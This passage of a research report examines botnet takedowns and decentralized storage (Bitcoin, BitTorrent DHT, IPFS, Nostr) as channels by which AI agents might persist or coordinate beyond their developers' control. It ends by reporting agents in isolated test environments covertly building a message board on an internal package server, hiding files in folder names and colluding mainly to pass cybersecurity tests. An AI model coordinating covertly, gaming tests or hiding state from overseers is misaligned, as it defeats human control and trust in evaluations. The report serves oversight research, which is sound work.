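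Two weeks after Microsoft filed the case, its lawyer Richard Boscovich declared success in *ZeroAccess criminals wave white flag*. He took the message as a surrender and wrote that the criminals appeared to have abandoned the botnet. But ITPro reported that researchers working with the security company Damballa considered 62 percent of the infrastructure still usable, and that Dell SecureWorks thought it "far from clear" whether the operation had succeeded.

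The botnet did recover, as the doubters had said it could, but it was far smaller. Dell SecureWorks saw it resume activity from March 21 to July 2, 2014, and again on January 15, 2015. Researchers counted 55,208 addresses over nine days in January 2015, whereas Microsoft had counted more than 800,000 active machines on any given day before the takedown. The operators had made no visible attempt to infect new computers and were using what remained of the old network, which had been idle for months but still accepted their instructions.

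### Gameover Zeus and Operation Tovar, 2014

Gameover Zeus was the peer-to-peer version of Zeus that Rossow and colleagues had found hard to sinkhole. It stole banking passwords, and the FBI blamed it for losses of more than $100 million. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* cited researchers' estimates that it had infected between 500,000 and 1 million computers, about a quarter of them in the United States.

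Rossow and colleagues had concluded that lasting success would require both attacking the peer-to-peer layer and getting several domain registries to cooperate. Operation Tovar did both on May 30, 2014. Defenders redirected the links between bots. They also redirected the proxies, which were bots that relayed stolen data to the criminals, and law enforcement seized backup domains. The Shadowserver Foundation ran some of the infrastructure and sent internet providers separate lists of the infected machines seen in each layer.

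A federal court in Pittsburgh issued civil and criminal orders that allowed the FBI to redirect the bots to replacement servers and collect their addresses. Police from more than ten countries took part, with technical help from Dell SecureWorks and CrowdStrike. The Justice Department said that investigators did not read the contents of victims' computers. It also charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, as an administrator of the botnet.

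By July all or nearly all of the active bots were communicating only with the substitute server, according to *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*. The number of infected computers had fallen by 31 percent. The malware on the remaining computers would stay cut off from the criminals only as long as defenders kept control of the server and the domains.

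The old network did not come back, but on July 10 Dell SecureWorks found a new version of the malware in spam email. The criminals had begun rebuilding without the peer-to-peer system, which was supposed to survive takedowns, and had returned to central servers with domain names that changed according to a formula. This design was easier to attack. Researchers at Arbor Networks worked out some of the names in advance and sinkholed them, as Help Net Security's *New Gameover Zeus variant steadily rebuilds downed botnet* reported.

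### Mozi, 2023

Mozi infected more than 1.5 million routers, digital cameras and similar devices after 2019, according to The Record. It communicated through BitTorrent's distributed hash table, which the malware Glassworm also used later. In July 2021 the Chinese research team 360 Netlab announced the arrest of Mozi's author, in a post that Security Affairs reproduced. The botnet kept running for two more years with no known new owner. Dark Reading's *Somebody Just Killed the Mozi Botnet* reports that the security company ESET still tracked more than 200,000 bots in 2023.

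Mozi's activity then collapsed, in India on August 8, 2023 and in China on August 16. In September ESET found the cause, an update that someone had sent to the bots. It replaced Mozi with a stripped-down copy that still started up with the device but had none of Mozi's networking functions. Only a small fraction of working bots remained.

The update was signed with the operators' private key, and its code closely resembled the original. ESET therefore suspected either Mozi's creators or Chinese police who had forced the creators to cooperate. Nobody has publicly established which, so it is unknown whether a court or other authority approved the shutdown.

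Ten years earlier, Rossow and colleagues had written that if police captured the equipment an operator used to create commands, the police might be able to order the bots to clean themselves. Signatures keep defenders from forging commands, but anyone who obtains the signing key can command every bot at once.

### Does having no central server mean having no weak point?

Sality is the best evidence for the claim. It had no command server or backup channel, and it had been running for about five years when Rossow and colleagues failed to find a reliable way to sinkhole it. The botnet was still easy to observe, and their sensor logged more than 900,000 of its IP addresses in a day. Sality also depended on ordinary websites, because its bots shared URLs from which to download further malware, much as the blockchain malware of the 2020s fetches an address from a smart contract.

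Attacking a botnet's central servers is often less effective than attacking its peer-to-peer network. Five of the eight families that Rossow and colleagues compared used some central servers, for instance to collect stolen data, but operators could use the peer-to-peer layer to send the bots to new ones. In the December 2013 action against ZeroAccess, police had to find the replacement servers within hours. If they had taken a month, the fraud would probably have continued with little interruption.

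AI agents that tried to coordinate over such a network would have to decide which messages to trust. If they accepted messages from anyone, defenders could flood the network with false ones until the real ones were lost, as Holz and colleagues did to Storm. If they accepted only signed messages, every later run would need to know which signature to trust, and some agent or person would have to keep the private key. An investigator who found that key could sign instructions that the agents would accept.

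Agents would also lack the numbers that made these botnets durable. ZeroAccess could lose half a million bots and still function. If a few dozen agents ran their own network, it could be gone within hours. They would more likely use a large public network, as Storm and Mozi did. Ordinary users would then keep the channel running, but the agents would still need machines of their own. ZeroAccess was able to resume in 2014 because tens of thousands of infected computers were still switched on and nobody had cleaned them.

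## How much data ledgers, storage networks and relays keep, and for how long

Data on a public network lasts only while the machines that hold it keep running. On some networks those machines belong to volunteers who may not know what they are storing, and on others to companies that charge for storage. How much data an agent could leave there, and for how long, depends largely on what the owners are willing to keep.

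### Blockchain entries and the Bitcoin dispute

The writer of a blockchain entry pays a single fee to add it. Operators of full nodes then store the entry for as long as they take part, usually without payment. Some nodes discard old blocks to save space, but others keep the whole history. An entry would disappear only if every node that kept it deleted it or users agreed to rewrite the chain.

Most Bitcoin nodes run a free program called Bitcoin Core. For years, by default, it did not pass on transactions with more than 83 bytes (about one short sentence) in the field meant for extra data. Version 30.0 raised this default to 100,000 bytes, according to release notes published on October 12 (Bitcoin Core, 2025). The notes add that this "effectively uncaps the limit", because a transaction reaches its maximum overall size first. Node operators can still restore the old limit.

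The change was already controversial when the developers accepted it in June, as The Block's *Bitcoin Core devs merge controversial OP_RETURN policy change into planned October release* reported. *Revert OP_RETURN Policy Changes in Bitcoin Core v0.30*, a request on the project's public tracker, asked for a return to 80 bytes, warning that larger entries would bring illegal material, including malware and images of child abuse, and set governments against Bitcoin. In the discussion under Bitcoin Core's *Finalise v30.0* (2025), one commenter claimed that 20 percent of the network had switched to other software to avoid the change. Another replied that if laws could destroy Bitcoin, it would already be dead. Protos' *Three sneaky changes in Bitcoin Core v30 are confusing node operators* described complaints from operators who wanted to keep such data out and found the new settings hard to follow.

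Both the old and new limits apply to what a node passes along before a transaction enters a block. Once a large entry is in a block, every node that follows the chain accepts it, whatever limit its operator has set. Operators can make it harder for an entry to get into a block, but they cannot remove it from the ledger afterward.

### Two-hour entries in BitTorrent's hash table

Writing to BitTorrent's distributed hash table is free, but entries expire unless somebody renews them. Loewenstern and Norberg designed the table only for contact details, but libtorrent's *BitTorrent extension for arbitrary DHT store* specifies a later extension that lets users store small pieces of any data. Each entry is stored on the computers of ordinary BitTorrent users whose identifiers are close to the entry's. These users are unpaid and may reject data longer than 1,000 bytes.

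BitTorrent nodes may drop an entry after two hours. The specification recommends sending it again once an hour to keep it alive, and *bep 0046*, a page on BitTorrent's official site, asks both publishers and readers to do this periodically. Some entries are fixed, while others can change if the holder of a private key signs a new version. Anyone who has the signed copy can renew an entry by sending it again, without needing the key.

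If a developer stopped every run of an agent that relied on such an entry, there might be nobody left to renew it, and it could expire within hours without a takedown. Someone else, such as a researcher, could renew it, but only if they knew about it and wanted to. Storm's operators also had to keep reposting their entries on Overnet in 2007.

### IPFS and the computers behind it

The InterPlanetary File System (IPFS) is mainly a way of finding files on other people's computers, though many people take it for permanent storage. When a user adds a file, software on their machine splits it into chunks and computes a content identifier, which is a hash of the contents. The machine then sends a short record, listing itself as a provider, to the 20 nodes whose identifiers are closest to the content's. Someone who wants the file looks up the record, connects to the provider, and uses the hash to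 verify the file. Changing even one character gives the file a new identifier, so readers who have only the old one will not find the new version.

Anyone who downloads a file from IPFS may offer it to others for several hours, so popular files gain extra copies. The software then deletes the file unless the user has "pinned" it, or told the software to keep it. Load Network's *IPFS Doesn't Store Your Files* points out that a file becomes unavailable if its only provider goes offline. Users who don't want to leave a computer running can pay a pinning service, but the service can later restrict access. Infura, a large gateway company, stopped issuing new keys for its IPFS service, and MetaMask's *How to pin IPFS files on Infura* explains that only keys active in late 2024 still work.

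*The Cloud Strikes Back* (Balduf, Keizer and colleagues, 2023) measured where IPFS nodes ran by crawling the network 101 times between April 18 and May 26, 2023. An average crawl found 25,772 nodes, of which 17,991 answered. Commercial data centers hosted 79.6 percent of the nodes it found. The largest provider, Choopa, hosted 29.3 percent, and the top three together hosted 51.9 percent. A crawl finds only the nodes that maintain the lookup table, so it misses most home computers, which are behind a router.

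These figures contradict *Design and Evaluation of IPFS* (2022), which found the system in 152 countries and 2,715 separate networks and, according to Balduf and colleagues, put the share of nodes in clouds below 3 percent. Balduf and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two studies counted nodes and how often they crawled the network. The earlier study counted every internet address it saw over many crawls, so a home computer that changed address was counted more than once. The same method gives 39.9 percent on the 2023 data, which is about half of 79.6 percent but still far above 3, so the counting method explains much of the gap but not all of it.

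The files also depended on clouds. Over 28 days, the researchers looked up the providers of 5.6 million items that users had requested. Nearly 95 percent of the items had at least one provider in a cloud, and 23 percent had providers only in clouds. If every cloud account had been closed, the other 77 percent would still have had a provider. But many of the providers outside clouds were home computers that others could reach only through an intermediary, and about 80 percent of such computers used an intermediary in a cloud.

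Most items appeared in IPFS traffic on only one to three days. Balduf and colleagues concluded that people used IPFS more to transfer files than to keep them. But their monitor caught only about 4 percent of the lookup traffic, so some files may have lasted longer than their data shows.

The network has since shrunk. Ramirez, Díaz-Aranda and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative to Crawlers*, crawled it 360 times in April 2026 and found an average of 8,166 nodes that answered in full, less than half the 17,991 of three years earlier. They also found a way to monitor the network without crawling all of it. Each node keeps a list of other nodes, and because identifiers are random, the list is close to a random sample of the network. If 30 percent of the entries on a few lists are in Germany, about 30 percent of the network probably is too. Estimates from only ten lists of about 169 entries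 each were typically within 10 percent of a full crawl's result, though less common countries and hosts were harder to estimate. The method does not show which files the nodes hold.

In *Network-level Censorship Attacks in the InterPlanetary File System*, Matter and Tran (2025) sampled 3,000 items in July 2025, deliberately choosing ones that many users were requesting. They found that most were in fewer than five separate networks, even counting temporary copies. An agent's notes would probably be in fewer places still, because other users are unlikely to want them.

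The network's size therefore protects any one file less than it may seem to. In a simulation, Balduf and colleagues removed 90 percent of the nodes at random, and 96 percent of the remaining nodes were still connected to one another. A reader could search that network and still not find a file whose only provider had been removed.

Companies and governments can also cut off access to a file that still exists. Many users reach IPFS through a gateway, a website that fetches files for them. According to Matter and Tran, Spain blocked the address of one gateway during the 2017 Catalan referendum to stop a voting app, but did not try to block IPFS itself. Balduf and colleagues were more worried about the new indexing services, which find files faster than the hash table does. A single company running such an index could hide a file if a government pressured it to.

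### Paying once for permanent storage

Arweave tries to cover the cost of long-term storage, which IPFS leaves to its users, with a single payment from the uploader. Part of that payment goes into a fund that is supposed to reward storage operators for decades, on the assumption that storage will keep getting cheaper. Load Network, a competing service, promises "pay-once-store-forever permanence".

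Arweave opened in 2018, so its promise of permanence has been tested for about eight years. The operators are businesses and hobbyists who expect to earn money, and they might use their disks for something else if the cryptocurrency in the fund that pays them lost most of its value. An operator can also refuse to store or serve a particular file, but the file would disappear only if every operator who had it did the same. Once the uploader has paid, the file does not depend on that person's computer or account, which makes it more like a blockchain entry than a pinned file on IPFS.

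Filecoin, another storage network, pays operators to hold a file for an agreed period. Balduf and colleagues thought such payments might help IPFS keep files for longer, but were unsure whether independent operators could compete with commercial clouds on price and quality.

### Nostr relays

The operator of a Nostr relay pays for the server and decides what it keeps. Nostr's *NIP-11 Relay Information Document* gives operators a standard form for publishing their own limits, fees and terms of service, but sets no common size limit. The form's sample value for the largest message is 16,384 bytes. The document's two examples of working relays, both of which charge for access, accept messages of up to 65,535 and 524,288 bytes.

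Nostr users who move to another relay cannot be sure who will see their posts there. *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024), a paper on a competing network, quotes Nostr's creator as writing that "there are no guarantees of anything".

Deletion is equally uncertain. Nostr's *NIP-09 Event Deletion Request* lets an author ask relays to remove a post. It says relays should comply, but acknowledges that nobody can delete a post from every relay. Relays should also keep the request indefinitely, so a deleted post leaves a trace. The request must be signed with the same key as the post, so a defender without an agent's key would have to persuade relay operators one by one to remove its posts.

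The number of operators involved would depend on how many relays hold a copy. Wei and Tyson (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Nostr Social Network*, collected 17.8 million posts from 712 relays, covering July to December 2023. They found 616 million copies, an average of 34.6 per post. The typical post had far fewer, since about half had 14 or fewer copies and a quarter had more than 49. About 7 percent were on a single relay.

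The relays were spread over 44 countries and 151 hosting networks, and no country or network had more than a quarter of them. Wei and Tyson simulated removing the relays with the most posts. More than 90 percent of posts were still available after they removed the top 30, and 71 percent after they removed the top 50. Removing the ten most important hosting networks left more than 80 percent of posts available. An earlier study found that the same kind of loss left less than 10 percent available on Mastodon, an older social network where each post depends on one home server.

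Individual relays were much less dependable. Between October and December 2023, half were online more than 99 percent of the time, but a fifth were down more than 40 percent of the time. Wei and Tyson classed 132 relays as dead, meaning that they had been offline for over a week and had not come back by the end of the study. That count understates the turnover because it excludes about 80 other relays that appeared briefly and then went offline for good.

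Money may be part of the reason. Of the 712 relays, 625 were free to use, and Wei and Tyson estimated that donations did not cover the running costs of 95 percent of those. Many operators seem to run relays as a hobby. But outages on paid relays lasted about as long as on free ones, and the researchers found no strong evidence that charging made a relay more reliable from day to day.

The study counts copies of posts but does not track them over the years, and it would miss any post that every relay had deleted before the researchers collected their data. Its results are good evidence that a Nostr post can survive the loss of many relays at once, but weak evidence that anyone will still have a copy in five years. The results also describe ordinary users, whose software usually sends each post to a list of popular relays, but a relay operator might well refuse an account after noticing that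 it belonged to an uncontrolled agent.

### A page of notes, a long log and a model

Suppose a page of notes takes 3,000 bytes and a long log of an agent's work takes 10 million bytes. An open-weight model with a trillion parameters takes about one terabyte (a trillion bytes) at one byte per parameter. The table compares these sizes with the published limits.

| System and published limit | Page of notes | Long log | Trillion-parameter model |
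|---|---|---|---|
| BitTorrent DHT entry: 1,000 bytes | 3 times the limit | 10,000 times | 1 billion times |
| Nostr message: 16,384 to 524,288 bytes in the specification's examples | Fits | 19 to 610 times | 2 million to 61 million times |
| Extra data in a Bitcoin transaction: 100,000 bytes by default | Fits | 100 times | 10 million times |
| IPFS file: no fixed limit | Fits | Fits | Fits if a provider has the disk space |

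Short notes, a plan, passwords and addresses could fit on a ledger or a relay. An entry in BitTorrent's table holds a paragraph at most, and lasts only as long as somebody keeps renewing it. Before October 2025 even a page of notes was far over Bitcoin Core's default limit, so the change affected what notes an agent could leave there, but the weights are still too large. The Block gives the maximum size of a Bitcoin block as 4 megabytes, and the network adds one about every ten minutes. A terabyte of weights would fill every block for more than four years, even if nobody used Bitcoin for payments.

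Storing a long log or a model on IPFS takes ordinary disk space, which someone has to supply. Based on the evidence from Balduf and colleagues, the supplier is often a cloud company's customer, whose account the company can close.

### Why hiding open weights may add little

An agent that runs on an unmodified open-weight model would gain little by storing a secret copy of the weights, because the publisher has already put them on public download sites. Companies, universities and hobbyists also keep their own copies, which the publisher cannot recall. If one site removed the model, a later run could look for it elsewhere. The agent would only have to store the model's name, which fits within every limit in the table, although the later run would still need a computer able to run the model.

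Weights that a developer has never published exist in few places, so a single stolen copy could be important. The same is true of an open model that somebody has retrained, if the agent's behavior depends on the retraining and nobody else has the result. At a terabyte, either would still be far too large for a Bitcoin transaction, a Nostr message or BitTorrent's distributed hash table, so it would have to be stored on disks whose owners can erase it.

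## Takedowns of botnets that used blockchains

In May 2026 a security company cut off the operators of Glassworm, a botnet that kept its server addresses on the Solana blockchain. iTnews' *CrowdStrike, Google slay 'unkillable' Glassworm botnet targeting devs* recalls that when researchers discovered this use of Solana, some reports suggested that nobody could kill the botnet. Three other criminal operations, Glupteba, Kimwolf and CanisterWorm, are also relevant to the claim that such botnets cannot be stopped. All four used a blockchain mainly to point infected machines to something else, which gave defenders other targets.

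### Glupteba, 2021–2022

Glupteba infected Windows computers, stole passwords and mined cryptocurrency, and its operators sold other criminals the use of victims' internet connections. The infected machines normally received commands from ordinary servers. Google's *Disrupting the Glupteba operation* reports that if those servers stopped responding, the malware looked up the latest transaction from a Bitcoin address written into its code and decrypted the short text attached to it to get the name of a replacement domain.

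In December 2021 Google worked with Cloudflare and other companies to take down servers and put warning pages in front of the Glupteba botnet's domains. Over the previous year it had closed 1,183 Google accounts and 908 cloud projects linked to the malware's distribution, and removed about 63 million Google Docs. It also sued two people, believed to be in Russia, for running the botnet. None of this affected the Bitcoin entries, and Google predicted that the operators would try to use them to regain control. The Record's *Google disrupts Glupteba botnet, files lawsuit against two Russians* made the stronger claim that the backup still let them control every infected machine.

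Glupteba's operators posted new domains to the Bitcoin blockchain as soon as Google acted against the botnet. Nozomi Networks, a security company, later searched the entire blockchain for Glupteba's entries and compared them with records of new domains. Three domains appeared in those records on December 6. The operators posted the first to Bitcoin on December 7, the day Google announced its action, and the other two over the next two days. They posted four more entries by December 29, then none for five months.

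The fallback therefore worked as intended, publishing a new address as soon as the old ones failed. The campaign still ended after about two months, making it the shortest of the four that Nozomi Networks identifies in Glupteba's history. Nozomi thinks Google's action was the likely reason it was so short.

The next campaign began in June 2022. It used 17 Bitcoin addresses, up from four in 2021, and ten times as many command servers hidden behind Tor, a network that conceals a server's location. (Nozomi Networks also gives a total of 15 addresses since 2019, which contradicts its count of 17 for 2022 alone.) Nozomi concluded that Google had probably not severely harmed the operation, since the operators had needed only about six months to build a much larger campaign from scratch.

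In November 2022, however, after a US court ruled against the operators, Google reported in *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet* that the number of infected machines had fallen by 78 percent over the year.

Nozomi Networks and Google measured different things. Nozomi counted Bitcoin addresses, hidden servers and malware samples. It examined more than 1,500 samples from a public scanning site, and one 2022 address appeared in 1,197 of them, according to The Hacker News' *Glupteba Botnet* (2022). That number reflects what people had uploaded to the site and is a poor guide to how many computers the botnet controlled. New Bitcoin addresses cost almost nothing to create, so a longer list is weak evidence of a larger botnet. Google's figure is more relevant, but Google was the plaintiff and published only the percentage. It also acknowledged that the operators had resumed work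 on some non-Google platforms and on household devices, which its count may have missed.

Glupteba survived and kept its Bitcoin backup. In a later analysis that The Hacker News reported, Unit 42 found that the malware had gained a component that takes control before the operating system starts, which makes it extremely difficult to detect and remove.

### Glassworm, May 2026

Glassworm had more ways to recover than Glupteba did. It infected software developers through malicious add-ons for code editors and tampered packages in public code libraries. Developers were valuable victims because their passwords let the operators put malware into software that other people install. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) reports that the operators used stolen passwords to poison more than 300 GitHub projects.

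A machine infected with GlassWorm could look for instructions in three public places. The operators put server addresses in notes attached to Solana transactions, stored settings in BitTorrent's distributed hash table, and hid part of a web address in the titles of Google Calendar events. A fourth channel, rented servers, delivered the malicious programs. SecurityWeek's *GlassWorm Botnet Disrupted* calls Solana the main channel and the other three backups, but CrowdStrike's account implies that the servers were essential, because the other channels mostly helped machines find them.

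On May 26, 2026, CrowdStrike disrupted all four of Glassworm's channels at the same time, with help from Google and the Shadowserver Foundation. If it had disrupted only one, the operators could have used the others to send infected machines to new servers. According to CrowdStrike, the machines can no longer receive the operators' instructions and instead contact a harmless server run by the company, a sinkhole like those used against peer-to-peer botnets. Shadowserver's chief executive, Piotr Kijewski, said in CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike disrupts Glassworm botnet that preyed on open-source supply chain* that his organization had helped with some analysis and data sharing, but that CrowdStrike had done most of the work.

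The partners could disrupt two of the channels because Google controls its calendar service and hosting companies control the servers they rent out. CrowdStrike has not explained how it dealt with Solana and BitTorrent, which no company controls. iTnews reports that CrowdStrike appears to have used an eclipse attack on BitTorrent's hash table, surrounding an entry with fake members of the network. Holz and colleagues tried the same attack on Storm. CrowdStrike declined to give details. It also referred to a "takeover" of several Solana wallets. iTnews asked what this involved, and whether CrowdStrike had captured the private keys, but published no answer.

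An eclipse attack on BitTorrent entries is plausible because they are short-lived and stay on nodes close to their identifiers. The attack failed against the Storm botnet because Overnet, the network Storm used, spread copies widely.

It is less clear what the "takeover" of the wallets involved. Nozomi Networks had argued that defenders could not take over Glupteba's Bitcoin channel because they would need the private key to post from the operators' address. If CrowdStrike did obtain the keys to Glassworm's wallets, it could have added newer entries directing the machines to its own server, which would fit what the machines now do. It may instead have worked through the companies whose gateways the malware used to read Solana. Knowing which method it used would help other defenders, who could ask the same gateway companies for help but cannot count on finding an operator's private key.

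A possible successor appeared about two weeks later. Security Point Break (2026) reported that the security company Socket had found malicious code-editor add-ons that again used Solana to fetch more malware. Socket called the new family GlassWASM and linked it, with medium confidence, to Glassworm's developer.

A return would not be surprising, because CrowdStrike thinks the operators are probably in Russia and did not announce any arrests. Adam Meyers, who leads the company's work against such groups, told CyberScoop that a takedown may not eliminate the group but forces it to spend time and money on rebuilding. GlassWASM is consistent with such rebuilding. Its add-ons could infect new victims, but they would not by themselves recover machines that now contact CrowdStrike. If Socket is right about the developer, the criminals lost their existing machines and perhaps two weeks.

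### Kimwolf, 2025–2026

Kimwolf turned to a blockchain because defenders kept taking its domains. The botnet hijacked Android TV boxes and other household devices, mainly to flood targets with traffic. Its operators started it in October 2025 using an older botnet, Aisuru, and it soon grew to millions of devices. So many of them looked up its control domains that these repeatedly outranked the domains of Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft in Cloudflare's public list of the most requested sites.

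The control domains' visibility made them an obvious target. XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* reported that unknown parties had taken them down at least three times, while Unit 42 counted two disruptions in December 2025. Kimwolf's developers responded by using the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), a directory on the Ethereum blockchain that links readable names to other information, much as the ordinary domain system links them to servers. Police can get a court order requiring a registrar to hand over an ordinary domain, but no registrar controls an ENS name. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* concluded that this left no company to serve with an order and no domain record to seize.

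That is true of the directory entry, but the infected devices still needed gateways to read it. The version of Kimwolf that Unit 42 found on February 3, 2026 listed five public gateways and tried them in random order. Two samples listed a sixth, which Unit 42 believes with moderate confidence the operators ran themselves on a single rented server. The command servers were also ordinary machines, and Unit 42 traced 22 related addresses to one hosting network in Saint Petersburg. American investigators would have trouble getting a Russian host to cooperate whether or not the botnet used Ethereum.

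The same version used a hidden Tor server as a backup if the Ethereum lookup failed. The operators also tried I2P, a smaller network in which volunteers' computers pass along encrypted traffic to hide who is communicating with whom. On the day Unit 42 found the new version, the operators wrote on Discord that they had accidentally disrupted I2P by trying to connect 700,000 infected devices to it.

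Lance James, I2P's original founder, told Krebs on Security (2026) that the network has 15,000 to 20,000 devices on a typical day. Kimwolf's devices would have outnumbered them by at least 35 to one, or by nearly 13 to one using Wikipedia's figure of 55,000. Many of the Kimwolf devices could not relay traffic, and ordinary users could no longer connect. About a week later, I2P was still running at roughly half its normal capacity.

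A botnet of Kimwolf's size could thus overwhelm a small volunteer network just by trying to use it, although a few dozen AI agents would not. Benjamin Brundage, founder of the security company Synthient, thought the operators wanted a stable backup and did not intend to bring I2P down. He also said the botnet had lost more than 600,000 devices because of a mistake the operators made that week.

On March 19, 2026, US authorities seized domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure used by Kimwolf and three other botnets, while Canadian and German police took action against people accused of running them. The US Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) gives the four botnets' combined size as more than three million devices and does not mention any action against Ethereum names. In May, police arrested a Canadian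 man accused of running Kimwolf, and he was later extradited to the United States.

It is unclear whether Kimwolf survived the seizure. In August, CyberScoop reported that, months after the seizure, the botnet was running the version that used Ethereum. But the samples and servers that Unit 42 described date from February 3 or earlier, more than six weeks before the seizure. CyberScoop also noted that someone other than the original developers might have made this version. Unit 42's evidence shows preparations for another takedown, but not that they worked.

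Even if this botnet is finished, the devices remain easy to hijack. In January Synthient published the weakness that had let Kimwolf spread quickly. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the disclosure slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but several other botnets then copied its method and competed for the same devices. When a TV box loses contact with one group's servers, another group can soon take it over, whatever happens to the first group's entry on Ethereum.

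### CanisterWorm, March 2026

CanisterWorm is named after canisters, the smart contracts on the Internet Computer blockchain. Canisters can deliver web content directly to visitors. The criminal group TeamPCP used one as a dead drop. Infected machines checked it for a program's web address, then downloaded and ran the program.

Eriksen (2026) wrote in *TeamPCP deploys CanisterWorm on NPM following Trivy compromise* that the canister had "no single takedown point" and had not seen a campaign use one this way before. The malware spread through npm, the public code library. Stolen passwords let the attackers add it to every package a victim could publish, and in one case they added it to 28 packages in under a minute.

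Over the following weekend the group used the same canister to distribute a program that erased data on machines set to Iran's time zone or to Farsi. Eriksen told Krebs on Security (2026) that the program was available only for a short time, because the attackers kept removing it and putting it back with new features. While it was offline, the canister sent visitors to a joke music video on YouTube. Eriksen knew of no reliable way to tell whether the program had destroyed any data.

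Somebody may then have disabled the canister. Particle.news' *Researchers Link Iran-Targeted 'CanisterWorm' to Trivy Supply-Chain Breach* reported a takedown after a short period of activity, but did not identify who was responsible. This is weak evidence, because Particle.news summarizes other outlets' reporting, and the attackers had repeatedly switched the malware off themselves, which could look much like a takedown to an outside observer.

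A takedown of CanisterWorm was at least possible, because the worm read its instructions through a web gateway covered by rules from DFINITY, the foundation behind the Internet Computer. DFINITY's *CODE OF CONDUCT icp0.io (ic0.app) BOUNDARY NODES* sets out what canisters may deliver through such gateways. Its *Appealing a Violation of the Code of Conduct* tells owners how to contest a block on a canister's web address, so such blocks are an established procedure.

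The network's participants can also vote to delete a canister. DFINITY's *Nintendo Incident*, written after an earlier dispute over content, explained that anyone can propose a deletion. It warned that the owner could pay the minimum fee and publish the material again, so new copies would probably have to be removed repeatedly. But a new copy would normally have a different address, and machines already infected would go on checking the old one.

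A canister also stays online only while somebody pays for it, so it is less permanent than an entry in a Bitcoin transaction. Reports that call both "blockchain-based" can obscure this difference.

Later in 2026, Krebs on Security reported on a police case against alleged members of TeamPCP.

### What the defenders cut and what was left

| Case | Use of the blockchain | What defenders cut | What was left | What happened next |
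|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glupteba, December 2021 | Backup domains on Bitcoin | Servers, domains and Google accounts | Bitcoin entries, many infected machines, and the operators | New entries within a day; a new campaign after about six months; 78 percent fewer infected machines after a year |
| Glassworm, May 2026 | Server addresses on Solana | All four channels | Old Solana entries and the operators | A possible successor after about two weeks |
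| Kimwolf, March 2026 | Names on Ethereum that led to command servers | Domains and servers; one alleged operator arrested later | Devices that are easy to hijack; no reported action against the Ethereum names | Unclear whether the original group continued |
| CanisterWorm, March 2026 | Address of a program, in a canister on the Internet Computer | The canister, according to one weak report | Unclear | A police case against alleged members of the group |

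Defenders disrupted the botnets that used Bitcoin and Solana without erasing anything from either blockchain. They targeted the servers that the entries pointed to or the infected machines' access to new instructions, and in Kimwolf's case also the alleged operators. CanisterWorm is the only reported case of somebody disabling the blockchain program itself, and that program ran on the network where this is easiest.

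### Can operators rebuild from the record?

The effects of a takedown may be temporary. If the blockchain record survives, the operators can rent a new server, post its address, and regain control of the infected machines. Glupteba's operators did almost exactly this in December 2021. A botnet that relied only on ordinary domains, as Mariposa did, would have had more trouble recovering.

To use a blockchain record that survives a takedown, an operator needs the private key, a new server, and machines that still run the malware and can reach a gateway. The blockchain supplies none of these. If defenders have captured the key, the record's permanence can work against the operator, who cannot delete the entries that defenders add.

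The old record also had a limited role in Glupteba's return in 2022. Nozomi Networks lists 17 addresses for that campaign, none of them among the four from 2021. A machine that still had the 2021 malware would have checked an address where nothing new appeared after December 2021. Some machines may have followed the December entries to a working server and received newer malware there. Otherwise the operators had to infect computers again, as they would have without Bitcoin.

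Kelihos and Gameover Zeus also came back after takedowns, though neither used a blockchain. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *Retadup Worm Resurfaces 7 Years After Takedown to Spread CoffeeLoader Malware* (2026) reported that revived servers of a botnet taken down in 2019 were distributing malware again. A comeback is therefore poor evidence that a blockchain helped a botnet return. Whether the operators are still free may matter more. The operators of Glupteba and Glassworm were apparently in Russia, beyond easy reach of the courts, and new malware followed both takedowns. Four cases are too few to settle the question, especially as three are less than a year old.

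The cases offer somewhat better support for cutting every channel at once. Google left Glupteba's Bitcoin backup working, and the operators used it within a day. CrowdStrike left Glassworm's machines with no channel that it knew of, and they began contacting CrowdStrike's server. The evidence for the second result comes mainly from CrowdStrike, but the reasoning is sound, because a single surviving lookup can direct machines to replacements for the channels that were cut.

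Cutting every channel is practical against malware partly because malware checks only the channels specified in its code, so researchers who have analyzed a sample usually have a complete list. For an AI agent, that list might be incomplete. If an agent found its usual message board empty, it could search for another or start one somewhere nobody had thought to watch. The other agents would still have to find the new board, and at least one of them would have to be running after the takedown.

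## How AI agents used improvised message boards in 2026

In 2026, agents built by OpenAI repeatedly found places to leave messages for one another, including a software server inside the company, a nearly abandoned German wiki and several smaller websites. Most of what they wrote was about how to pass the tests they were taking.

### OpenAI's package repository, May to July

OpenAI tested its agents in isolated environments, where they could download software from an internal server called a package repository. OpenAI's technical report traces the first message to May 12, when an agent in training needed a file it could not reach and left a note on the server asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own.

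OpenAI staff came across this activity more than once before the company understood its importance. An internal team saw some of it around May 26. On June 27 a security alert led responders to what they recognized as an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The agents' heavy traffic crashed the server on July 4. OpenAI took it offline the next day and then switched to an empty replacement, so the agents could no longer reach the old messages.

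Tests restarted on July 7, and within about 20 hours agents were communicating again. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. There are 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

The main board began late on July 8. An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 had concluded that its task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same server, and asked them for help by putting its question in the name of a folder. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. According to METR, roughly 1,200 of them had used the board by July 13 and had sent more than 70,000 messages and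 files.

Folder names have to be short, so agents shared files by encoding them as text and splitting each one across many names. METR identified 5,855 files in 1,048,169 pieces, or about 180 pieces per file, and could decode 4,489 of the files. If the two pieces that METR published are typical, the files total about 140 million bytes, which is about one seven-thousandth the size of a trillion-parameter model.

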